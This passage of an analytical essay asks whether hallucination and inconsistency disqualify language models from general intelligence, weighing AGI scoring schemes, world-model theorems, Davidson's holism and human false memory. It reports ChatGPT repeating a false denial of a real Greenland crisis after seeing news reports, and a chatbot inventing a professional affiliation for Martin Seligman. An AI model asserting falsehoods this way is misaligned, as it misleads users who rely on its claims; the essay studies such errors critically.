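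The figure of 16 depends heavily on a number that Fourati chose mainly to keep the geometric mean from being zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and a single zero makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati raises every zero to one millionth. His main text puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and his appendix on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the second fits the published 16; the first would give about 10. On the 0-to-1 scale, raising zeros to one hundredth instead would give 39.

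A stricter mean doesn't necessarily penalise hallucination more. If GPT-5 stopped hallucinating and nothing else changed, its retrieval score would double from 40 to 80 out of 100. That would raise the arithmetic mean by four points but the geometric mean only from 16 to 17. Fourati considers a different improvement, raising memory storage from 0 to 30, which would add three points to the arithmetic mean but lift the geometric mean to about 55. The geometric mean depends mostly on the lowest score, and hallucination is only one part of the retrieval score, which isn't the lowest.

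Fourati's second example, which applies his method to 17 benchmarks, shows the same effect. Only one of them, SimpleQA Verified, tests factual knowledge alone. GPT-5.1 scored 34.9% on it but only 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, and its harmonic mean over all 17 is about 11. A perfect score on SimpleQA Verified would leave the mean at about 11, while matching Gemini 3 Pro's 23.4% on MathArena Apex would raise it to 27.5. A rule meant to expose gaps in general ability can therefore mainly measure performance on problems that very few people could solve.

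### How categories change the verdict

A hypothetical system can separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the categories. The system is perfect at everything except avoiding hallucination, where it scores zero. If avoiding hallucination counts as part of retrieval, the system scores 60 out of 100 for retrieval and 100 for each of the other nine abilities. If avoiding hallucination is instead an equally weighted eleventh ability, the retrieval score rises to 100, because only fluency is left in that category, and the new ability scores 0.

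| Where hallucination is scored | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside retrieval | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| As an eleventh ability | 91 | 0, or about 28 with Fourati's floor | 0 |

Both rows describe the same system. It scores nearly perfectly on even the harshest of the three means when hallucination is counted as part of retrieval. If hallucination is a separate ability, the geometric mean drops from 95 to 0, or to 28 if scores have a floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of categories and scoring rule, made before anyone tests the system, can therefore determine whether its errors disqualify it.

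The pass mark also affects the score. Suppose the system hallucinates on 6% of the questions. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it gets zero for the eleventh ability, and so its geometric mean is zero. If it instead gets 94 out of 100, for the 94% of questions without a hallucination, its geometric mean is 99.

Psychology probably can't tell us which categories are right in this case. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so an ability that nearly all healthy adults share to a similar degree may never show up as a separate factor, however important it is. Hendrycks and colleagues link each of their fluency tests to a named ability in the theory of human cognitive abilities, but they name none for hallucination.

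Fourati's own argument suggests a better rule, that a weakness should count heavily if it impairs other abilities. The imaginary system reads, reasons and calculates perfectly, so its hallucinations have apparently not impaired those abilities and shouldn't cancel out their scores. A critic could reply that short tests wouldn't reveal the damage, because in a project lasting several days, one invented fact can spoil all the work that depends on it. That is a reason to test systems on long projects directly, rather than assume the damage by choosing a mean that severely penalizes low scores.

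### Beyond the checklist

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues treat intelligence as a flat checklist. Weighting all abilities equally implies that speed matters as much as memory, but a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. A single round of testing also can't show whether an ability will last beyond that day. Reynolds thinks of general intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress, and he wants each ability weighted by how much it contributes to the rest.

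Reynolds's sample weights don't fit this argument very well. His main example of an unfair equal weight is a system that can't store memories, yet he lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%. He gives reasoning 14% and speed 6%. With these weights, GPT-5 would score about 64 instead of 57. Retrieval also falls to 7%, so if hallucination kept its share of that ability, it would be worth 2.8 points instead of 4. He calls the weights illustrative and open to revision.

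Reynolds's proposal for measuring self-correction is more useful for judging factual errors. A tester gives the system a hard task and typically allows five attempts, with a little feedback after each one except the last. Reynolds calculates how far the error rate falls between the first and last attempts as a share of the initial rate, so a drop from 80% to 20% scores 0.75. He reduces the score if errors rose at any point along the way. He excludes tasks on which the system makes few errors at first.

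This index scores whether a system recovers from a false statement and does not penalize the first one. If ChatGPT's replies about Greenland had been such a test, its initial denial would not have lowered its score, but it would have scored zero for continuing to deny the claim after Liu supplied news reports. A simple count of true and false answers would treat the two replies alike.

### Awareness of one's own ignorance

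*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg, proposes a framework with no total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties, one of which is metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. Metacognition includes knowing one's limitations, estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing and correcting mistakes, and judging where information came from.

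This lets us separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to recognise it. A model that doesn't know who won a prize and says so shows a gap in memory, while one that confidently names the wrong winner also shows a fault in metacognition. A reader on Daily Nous similarly suggests that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their answers might be weak, whereas a language model's errors are "completely unpredictable". The claim about language models is overstated, since researchers can measure how well a model's confidence predicts its errors, but Burnell and colleagues would count the ability to foresee one's own errors as part of intelligence.

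Their framework is also much stricter than a total score. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report where it falls among them on each faculty. They write that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Badly misplaced confidence could therefore disqualify a system that excels on the other nine faculties. This standard is severe if "lagging" means falling below the median, because half the adults in the sample will do that on any given faculty.

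Burnell and colleagues would also test a system together with its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues switch search off to test for hallucination. A model that invents facts when working from memory, but checks them online when it can, would therefore fail the hallucination test but might still do well on Burnell and colleagues' test. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. They suggest that people taking the same test should at least have the same tools.

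Even without a total score, a strength could still offset a weakness within a single ability. Evaluators have to combine several tests into one score for metacognition, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify how. In a simple average, skill at choosing how to study could offset severe overconfidence. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, and their paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so the framework hasn't yet produced results for any real model.

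*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) includes metacognition in a five-part profile for AI agents and proposes to measure all five parts by changing the conditions of a task and observing how the agent's behaviour changes. To test for factual errors, an evaluator could remove a key document and check whether the agent becomes less confident or invents the document's contents.

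## Why think that intelligence requires truths to be connected?

A critic can make errors count without writing reliability into the definition of general intelligence. The ability to solve new problems, on this view, already depends on knowledge that is mostly true and hangs together. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system can solve new problems.
2. Nobody can have memorised the solution to a new problem, so the system has to infer it from what it already knows.
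3. Inference is dependable only if the premises are mostly true and bear on one another.
4. A system that holds isolated or contradictory claims therefore lacks general intelligence.

Suppose someone in London asks whether an office in Canberra could join a call at 9 a.m. London time in January. To work this out, they need to know that Canberra keeps the same time as Sydney, that Sydney is normally ten hours ahead of Greenwich, and that clocks there go forward an hour for the southern summer. The call would start at 8 p.m. in Canberra. A system couldn't work this out if it could recite each fact but never combine them, and it would get the wrong time if one of the facts it used were false.

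One reason to require mostly true premises is that errors compound. If a conclusion depends on ten facts, and the system has a 90% chance of being right about each, independently of the others, it is right about all ten only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, that rises to 90%. Connections between facts also let a system check its answers in a way it can't check an isolated fact. If it can reach a yes-or-no answer by three independent routes, each right 90% of the time, the majority answer is right 97% of the time.

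So the third step is plausible, and the first is true by definition. The second, that solving a new problem takes inference from stored knowledge, is less clear. The conclusion, as worded, also doesn't follow from the three steps. A system may have a large, connected body of knowledge and some stray falsehoods. Even if all three steps are true, it could still solve new problems that don't involve those falsehoods.

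### Can a system manage without a model of the world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and reacting to it, without a stored description. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall can clean a room without a map. If Brooks is right, a system could handle new situations with very little knowledge, and false beliefs would matter less.

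Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this shortcut runs out once an agent can pursue goals with many steps. Their agent moves through an environment made up of states. In each state *s* it picks an action *a*, and the environment then passes to a next state *s′* with a certain probability, *P*. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limited error. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

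- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random.
- It can pursue compound goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", including goals that offer alternatives. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
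- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. δ is its failure rate.

Given all this, someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every probability, with an error of at most

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]*

If the true probability is 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Its maximum error is 0.22 at the same depth, but only 0.022 at a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model for long plans.

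In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with some probability *p*. The experimenter lets the robot choose between two goals. If it presses a red button, the door has to open at most *r* times in 100 pushes. If it presses a blue button, the door has to open more than *r* times. The robot can't change *p*, so its best choice is the more probable outcome. When *r* is 0, that is almost certainly blue, and when *r* is 99, it is almost certainly red. An ideal robot switches from blue to red when *r* reaches the median number of openings, which is about 100*p*. If it switches at 70, *p* is close to 0.7. A less than ideal robot may switch somewhat early or late, but it can't choose a much less probable outcome without exceeding its failure rate. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter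 recovers the whole model from the robot's choices.

Brooks could still be right about agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent has to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the theorem's other assumptions. It extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. For agents that choose partly at random, the recovered estimates are less accurate, and the result applies only if the agent's failure rate is below one half.

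Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about failure rates. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agent did well on average, and the error shrank as agents learned to reach deeper goals. So an agent can fail completely at one task and still have a good model of its environment, at least when the environment is this simple.

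### Where a wrong model does no harm

The theorem is the best support for the argument from coherence, but it supports less than a critic of language models might want. It concerns what happens after an action, so a fact such as a researcher's birthday matters only if the result of some action depends on it. It also allows an agent to be badly wrong about rare events. An agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 has an error bound of about 0.005 for an event with a probability of one in a thousand. That bound is nearly five times the probability, so the agent might well treat the event as impossible.

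Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, take this further. They prove that an imperfect agent that decides only from its goal and current state will fall below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently deep goal. No realistic agent is equally good everywhere, so they replace the guarantee for the whole environment with guarantees for single transitions. To buy something online, for example, an agent may have to log in, choose the right version of an item and submit the form. It has to predict these steps well, but it can be completely wrong about anything that its route to the goal doesn't involve. *World model* is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that such a model needn't capture every aspect of the environment.

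People have long got by with wrong models too. In the second century the astronomer Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre travelled around a larger one. Astronomers used this model for about 1,400 years to predict where the planets would appear, usually to within a few degrees. Those predictions depended only on the planets' directions, which the model got roughly right. It was much worse at predicting other things. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon gave good positions but implied that the Moon sometimes comes almost twice as close as at other times, so that it should look almost twice as wide, which it plainly doesn't. In 1610 Galileo's telescope showed Venus going through a full set of phases, which was impossible in Ptolemy's arrangement.

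The astronomers who relied on this theory were generally intelligent, so a false belief can't rule out general intelligence merely because it is fundamental. Dependable inference requires premises that are accurate about the problem at hand. But a critic can reply that general intelligence includes handling new problems, and a new problem may depend on the part of the model that earlier problems didn't test, so good results on familiar tasks don't show that the rest of the model is sound.

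The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent asserts. A robot could plan perfectly and answer every question about its surroundings falsely, and it would still meet all the conditions. This changes if its goals include informing someone. If the goal is for a user to catch a train, giving the wrong departure time is an action with a predictable bad result, so an agent that is good at such goals has to get departure times right. Even then, the theorem shows only that a competent agent has an accurate model. A false answer doesn't show that the model is missing, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can have a world model and still fail through poor planning. They also decline to draw conclusions about what an agent "knows".

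### One belief needs many others

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached the idea of connected truths differently, by asking what a creature or machine must be like to have any beliefs. A 1990 essay, reprinted in Davidson (2004), *Problems of Rationality*, considers a computer that can tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. Davidson denies that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He also denies that a chess computer wants to win, unless it has some general idea of winning and other desires that compete with this one. He concluded that a machine with even one belief would need "a very great many other thoughts and desires", but he didn't conclude that machines can't think.

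His paper "Rational Animals" (1982) makes the same point about a dog that barks up an oak after the cat has slipped into a maple. Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025) explains that we say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but the dog probably has no general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. Without these, there is little reason to describe its belief as about a tree.

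Davidson's argument that most of the connected beliefs must be true starts from how we interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. We can't tell what the speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the words mean. We can only begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things. If someone regularly makes the same sound when a rabbit runs past, we guess that the sound means *rabbit*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this "principle of charity" combines an assumption of coherence, that the speaker's beliefs fit together rationally, with one of correspondence, that the simplest beliefs are about whatever causes them. We can say that a person who thinks whales are fish is wrong about whales only because that person also knows that whales are large, live in the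 sea and come up to breathe. Without enough of these true beliefs, nothing would make the false one a belief about whales.

This is a problem for critics of AI who might want to use Davidson's argument. When Lewis Liu complains that ChatGPT mistook a real crisis over Greenland for a fabrication, he takes its replies to be about Greenland, the Western alliance and a screenshot. If the replies express beliefs, Davidson's principle implies that ChatGPT has many true beliefs about these things, and that describing a model's error more precisely requires assuming that the model gets more right.

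The critic can reply that the model produces text but has no beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains how a system could represent things without believing them. A belief is correct only if it is true, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, and a state that isn't subject to this standard isn't a belief. But if language models have no beliefs, they would lack them even if they were perfectly accurate, so their errors are no longer what counts against them.

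Davidson might have denied beliefs to language models for this kind of reason. He held that thoughts require the right sort of history, so a thought about stars or squid has to trace back, through some chain of causes, to actual stars or squid. He imagined a bolt of lightning that by chance turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" would answer questions as accurately as Davidson, yet on Davidson's view it would have no thoughts. He later regretted the example, but it distinguishes two requirements that are easy to confuse, accuracy and the right causal history.

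Other philosophers reject the holism itself. Michael Dummett objected that if understanding any sentence depends on the whole language, nobody could learn a language bit by bit, as everyone does. Davidson also set no threshold for "very many" or "most", so we can't use his view to determine how many isolated falsehoods are too many. His argument is about belief, so applying it to general intelligence requires the further premise that only believers can be intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, for example, doesn't require belief.

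### Does the system have to care?

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, thought that computers lacked commitment, or in his phrase, that they don't "give a damn". *Haugeland's Understanding*, which applies his work to language models, takes this to mean that real understanding requires a capacity for care and responsibility. Haugeland's book *Having Thought* (1998) connects this requirement to truth. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that he wanted to show how even a whole community can misidentify an object. If that were impossible, whatever people agreed to call gold would be gold, and there would be no objective fact to get right.

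His answer relies on how scientists and other skilled people treat impossible results. Their understanding of a subject rules out some combinations of observations. When such a combination turns up anyway, a committed investigator has to repeat the measurement, look for a flaw in the method or, if all else fails, change the theory. Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which requires a system to treat its representations as answerable to the world and to correct them when the two conflict. He thought existing AI could only reckon.

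On this view, intelligence shows in how someone responds to a contradiction, so holding contradictory beliefs doesn't by itself show a lack of it. Suppose an accountant finds a $27 difference between two totals that should match. A careless accountant would pick the more convenient figure, but a good one would notice that 27 is divisible by nine, a common sign that somebody has swapped two digits, and look for the entry.

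The good response probably doesn't require *caring* about the truth, though. A computer program that checks mathematical proofs rejects every invalid step it finds without caring whether the proof is correct. If a system reliably noticed conflicts and traced them to their source, it would solve the same problems whether or not it was committed to the truth. Haugeland and Smith could still deny that it understands what it is doing, but that is a separate question from whether it is generally intelligent, because general intelligence, as an ability, depends on whether the system does the tracing.

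### How far does a falsehood spread?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, illustrates the argument in his October 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. He imagines handing a pebble to a geologist and lying about the beach it came from. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough. Facts are linked by cause and effect, so a false claim will clash with true ones, including some that the liar has never heard of. A liar who wants to avoid discovery has to lie about those facts too. For example, a man who invents a business trip has to invent secret negotiations to explain why he can't discuss it. When his wife or friend offers to ring his boss, he has to invent an absence from the office as well.

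Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this always happens, and writes that "not all lies spin out of control". One reader went further, commenting that electromagnetism holds a pebble together, so almost the same pebble could exist in a universe with a very different law of gravity. Yudkowsky reports in a follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, that another reader, a geologist, undermined a related example by remarking that most driveway pebbles come from beaches anyway. Facts are linked, but many of the links are too weak for anyone to use.

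The man with the business trip has to tell more lies only because someone asks a related question and he wants to keep his story straight. Within one answer, a false date can lead a language model to adjust other dates to match, since it continues from what it has already written. But in a new conversation, it may give the right date and contradict its old answer.

A false premise can therefore cause more errors in a coherent system. Suppose a system wrongly holds that a bridge opened in 1950, when it opened in 1850. If its claims are well connected, it will infer that an engineer who died in 1870 didn't build it, that the artist invented the stagecoaches in an early picture of it, and that the bridge is too new for a certain kind of protection. A system with poorly connected claims would get only the date wrong. Anyone who counted false statements would rank the second system higher. The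 first does better only when it finds the engineer's signed drawings, because it can then correct all its mistakes together.

In standard logic, any claim follows from a contradiction. Suppose a reasoner claims both that a bridge opened in 1850 and that it did not. The first claim implies that either the bridge opened in 1850 or the Moon is made of cheese. The second claim rules out the first alternative, so the Moon is made of cheese. If a reasoner had to accept every logical consequence of its claims, a single contradiction would commit it to every falsehood.

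No actual reasoner works like this. Rules of logic determine what follows from a set of premises, but nobody has to believe the result, and a sensible person who derived the claim about cheese would give up a premise instead. Some logicians use "paraconsistent" systems, in which one step of the derivation is invalid. A language model produces likely continuations of a text rather than listing the consequences of its claims, and a contradiction about a bridge doesn't make a claim about cheese a likely continuation.

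Davidson's work on irrationality helps to show when contradictions do harm. Marcia Cavell's introduction to *Problems of Rationality* quotes his distinction between accepting a contradictory proposition and accepting each of two contradictory propositions separately. Hardly anyone believes that a shop is both open and shut, but plenty of people hold one belief in one context and its opposite in another. Davidson explained this by supposing that the mind has several partly independent structures of belief. Contradictory beliefs do harm when a single task depends on both. A travel plan that has a flight landing at 2 p.m. on one page and 4 p.m. on another could lead the traveller to book a 3 p.m. train and miss it. This harm doesn't depend on the logical principle that any claim follows from a contradiction.

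### Coherent and wrong

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and critic of AI, thinks by contrast that language models have coherence but lack contact with reality. In Mind Matters' *Why AI Breaks Down Where Human Creativity Begins*, he sets out two theories of truth. On the correspondence theory, "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat really is on the mat. On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits into a system of other accepted truths.

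His example is AskMartin, a chatbot trained on the writings of the psychologist Martin Seligman. While giving sensible advice to a person with a broken back, it said that Seligman had worked with the Reeve Foundation, a charity co-founded by the actor Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed in a riding accident. Seligman had never worked with the foundation or even heard of it, although the claim fitted the conversation, his career and the foundation's purpose very well.

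Claims can be coherent and still be false. A good crime novel contains several coherent accounts of the murder, at most one of which is right, and adding detail to the others doesn't make them true. Coherence is at best evidence of truth, and it is good evidence only when some of the claims come from independent observations of the world. If three witnesses who haven't spoken to each other describe the same car, the car probably existed, but agreement among three details that one witness invented is no evidence that it did.

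Larson doesn't contradict the critics who find models incoherent, because he uses "coherence" to mean that a model's answer fits the statistical patterns of its training text. An answer can fit those patterns and still contradict what the same model wrote a minute earlier. Part of his evidence is also weak. He notes that when Seligman asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which theory describes how it knows things, it chose coherence. But a model produces text about its own workings in the same way as it produces other text, so Claude's answer shows very little about how it knows things.

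In a second article, Mind Matters' *Just When Human Reason is Most Productive — AI Makes Things Up*, Larson writes that models "do not perceive, experiment, or refine their understanding in response to new evidence". That no longer describes the systems people use. Coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again, and many chatbots search the web. Larson's description is more accurate for a model that answers from its weights alone. But even that model has some second-hand contact with the world, much as a historian has with ancient Rome, because much of its training text was written by people who had observed what they described.

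Larson's main contrast is with scientific discovery. He says that a physicist who proposed relativity in a Newtonian world wasn't seeking coherence with prior knowledge. But Einstein started largely from an apparent conflict between two successful theories, Newton's mechanics and electromagnetism, about the speed of light. He gave up the ordinary idea of time to remove that conflict. The desire for coherence helped produce the discovery, though only observation could show that the new theory was better than other coherent ones.

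If Liu's diagnosis is right, ChatGPT rejected reports of a serious dispute between allies over Greenland because the news conflicted with a large body of connected, formerly reliable knowledge about how the alliance behaves. The error would then have come from keeping its claims coherent, not from a lack of connection between them.

### Premises that a system cannot revise

In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Ben Geudens (2026), who writes the newsletter Popular AI, objects that the usual definitions of general intelligence reward efficient problem-solving within whatever picture of the world a system was given. He would also require "epistemic generality", the ability to discover that one's basic assumptions are false, incomplete or contradictory and to rebuild one's understanding accordingly, and "normative generality", the same ability applied to goals. In his view, a system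 without these abilities may solve problems brilliantly and still not be generally intelligent.

This is a better argument than the four steps it resembles, because it doesn't require a system to be free of falsehoods. It also explains why connections matter, since a system can discover that a claim is false only if the claim conflicts with something else it holds or observes. If nothing else bears on the claim, the system will carry the error into every new problem where the claim matters. Ptolemy's successors could eventually drop his theory because it had consequences for the phases of Venus and they cared enough to check them.

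Geudens doesn't say how deep or lasting a revision has to be. A language model can accept a correction from a document and reason well from it for the rest of a conversation, but its weights usually stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the old assumption. This could count as a failure to revise, or as a successful revision followed by a failure of memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues score as a separate ability. Geudens also treats a system that is forbidden to question a premise the same as one that is unable to. A company might train a chatbot to defend an official line that the same model could easily rebut under other instructions. The chatbot would be untrustworthy on that subject, but its answers about it would tell us little about its general ability.

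Readiness to revise isn't enough either. A model that dropped any claim as soon as a user objected would seem open-minded to a tester who only corrected real mistakes. The tester would also have to object to true claims, with a forged screenshot or a confident but bad argument, to see whether the model held on to them.

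## Would the same standard disqualify people?

A critic may say that general intelligence requires true premises, connected claims or a readiness to revise them. Any such standard must be one that people can meet, because they are the only undisputed examples of general intelligence. Some standards can be rejected without considering specifically human weaknesses, because no finite thinker could meet them.

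### Limits on any thinker

Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* quotes Turing's lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, in which he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Turing was answering an objection to thinking machines based on theorems by Kurt Gödel and himself, which show that no machine that follows fixed rules can correctly settle every mathematical question. He replied that one could let the machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques.

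Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a related theorem about language models. For any computable model, there is a possible set of truths that the model gets wrong somewhere, however its developers train it. The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take three models and three yes-or-no questions:

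| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses A's answer to the first question, B's to the second and C's to the third, so each model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an infinite list of models, including every stage of each model's training. For questions with many possible answers, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer that differs from those of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

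The proof of this theorem chooses the truths after the answers, in order to contradict them. Facts about geography aren't chosen that way, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must be wrong about the capital of Australia, even though people often cite it as proof that nobody can stop hallucination. Xu and colleagues also point out that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't cover a model with outside information about the truth, such as search results. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorem and adds that a second language model can't catch every error, because the theorem applies to the checker too. It applies equally to human checkers. The proof only requires that those who answer can be put in a list, so three people could take the places of A, B and C.

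A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users choose from an endless list, asking the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. If a model is wrong about every question after the twentieth, its users will see an error about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination as low as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

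The proof relies on a crude program that memorises the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions, so it isn't a practical way to build a better chatbot. But it does show that if a model often hallucinates about ordinary facts, the cause is its data, its training or its computing limits, and the theorem doesn't excuse the errors. The program can't solve any new problems, so it also shows that a near-zero error rate doesn't guarantee general intelligence.

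### Nobody's beliefs are all consistent

A critic might give up on infallibility and ask only that a system never contradict itself. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) calculated how long it would take to check a set of beliefs for consistency using a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false among the basic statements the beliefs are built from. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Three independent statements need eight rows, and each further statement doubles the number, so 138 statements need about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and had been running since the Big Bang, which Cherniak put at 20 billion years ago, would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows. He roughly estimated that a human mind holds three million items, counting words, memories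 and skills.

This overstates the difficulty in practice, because the truth table is the most laborious method available. Modern software routinely checks many thousands of statements at once by exploiting patterns in how they are connected, but nobody has found a method that is fast for every set. The problem is worse for beliefs that contain words such as "every" and "some". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle all such cases. Cherniak aimed the example partly at philosophers who, like Davidson, interpret speakers by assuming that their beliefs fit together, though no brain or computer can check that they fit perfectly.

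It may even be sensible to hold beliefs that can't all be true. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes, with good reason, every statement in a new book, but admits in the preface that some must be false because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Both attitudes seem right. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is only about 5%.

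Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted that this was perhaps unwelcome, since it means the author has to change something. Many philosophers have instead concluded that rationality doesn't always require consistency. The conflict disappears if we describe the author's beliefs as probabilities, because someone can be 99% sure of each claim and 95% sure that the book contains a mistake without contradiction.

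*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) points out that whether it is reasonable to admit to a false belief depends on how many beliefs the admission covers. It is absurd to assert one thing and add that it is false, and not much better to assert two things and add that one of them is false. But it is reasonable for a person to say that at least one of all their beliefs is false. So a contradiction somewhere in the millions of things a language model might assert is weak evidence against its intelligence, while one between neighbouring sentences is much harder to excuse.

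### Beliefs in separate compartments

The philosopher David Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explains in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he never believed all three together. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations, and the street's direction and the railway's direction belonged to different fragments. When he put them together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran from northeast to southwest.

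Robert Stalnaker, another American philosopher, used the same idea to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* summarises his view that our beliefs are divided among separate belief-states. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, add that a person may be able to access information for one purpose and not for another. Their character Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden. When he hears her name, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he is puzzled. Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers can spell "dreamt", yet they have to think for a while before it comes to mind.

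People can miss important conclusions because they don't connect facts they already know. Cherniak reports that, at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. Nobody concluded that the moulds might be releasing something that kills bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had categorized the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as theory. Sorting memories into categories is useful because a person who had to search every memory before answering a question would never answer, but people may take years to connect facts in different categories.

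A language model that gives the right date in one conversation and the wrong one in the next is therefore not obviously worse than Lewis. It is fairer to compare how each responds when the conflicting claims come together. Lewis corrected his map as soon as he noticed the problem. ChatGPT had both Liu's news reports and its own denial of the Greenland crisis in the same conversation and still repeated the denial, so its error is harder to excuse as a failure to retrieve the right information.

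### What people misremember and invent

People also state falsehoods with confidence, even on very easy tasks. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of related words, such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, and asked them to write down the words they remembered without guessing. Each list left out the word that connected the others, which for this list was *sleep*. The students wrote down the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% of the time in the second, which used longer lists. In a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had heard, and many said they specifically remembered hearing them.

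Falsely remembering that a list of words included the word that sums them up should not count against anyone's intelligence. Later experiments found that young children make this error less often than adults, and patients with amnesia less often than healthy people. Apparently, people have to grasp and remember what the words have in common before they can make it. The likelihood ratio for this error may well be above 1, which would make it evidence for intelligence.

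Healthy people can also invent explanations for things they never did. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In many of the other cases, they justified a choice they hadn't made, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

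Neurologists use the word "confabulation" for a more serious condition, in which brain damage leads patients to produce false memories without meaning to deceive anyone. Armin Schnider described a woman who insisted on leaving hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30 years old. Confabulation is common in the early stages of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. Patients with the syndrome can score in the normal range on intelligence tests while remembering almost nothing new, but many can't live alone. Anyone who defends language models by comparing them with these patients therefore has to accept that confabulation at this level is a severe disability, even when it leaves much of intelligence intact.

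### Clever people with bad reasons

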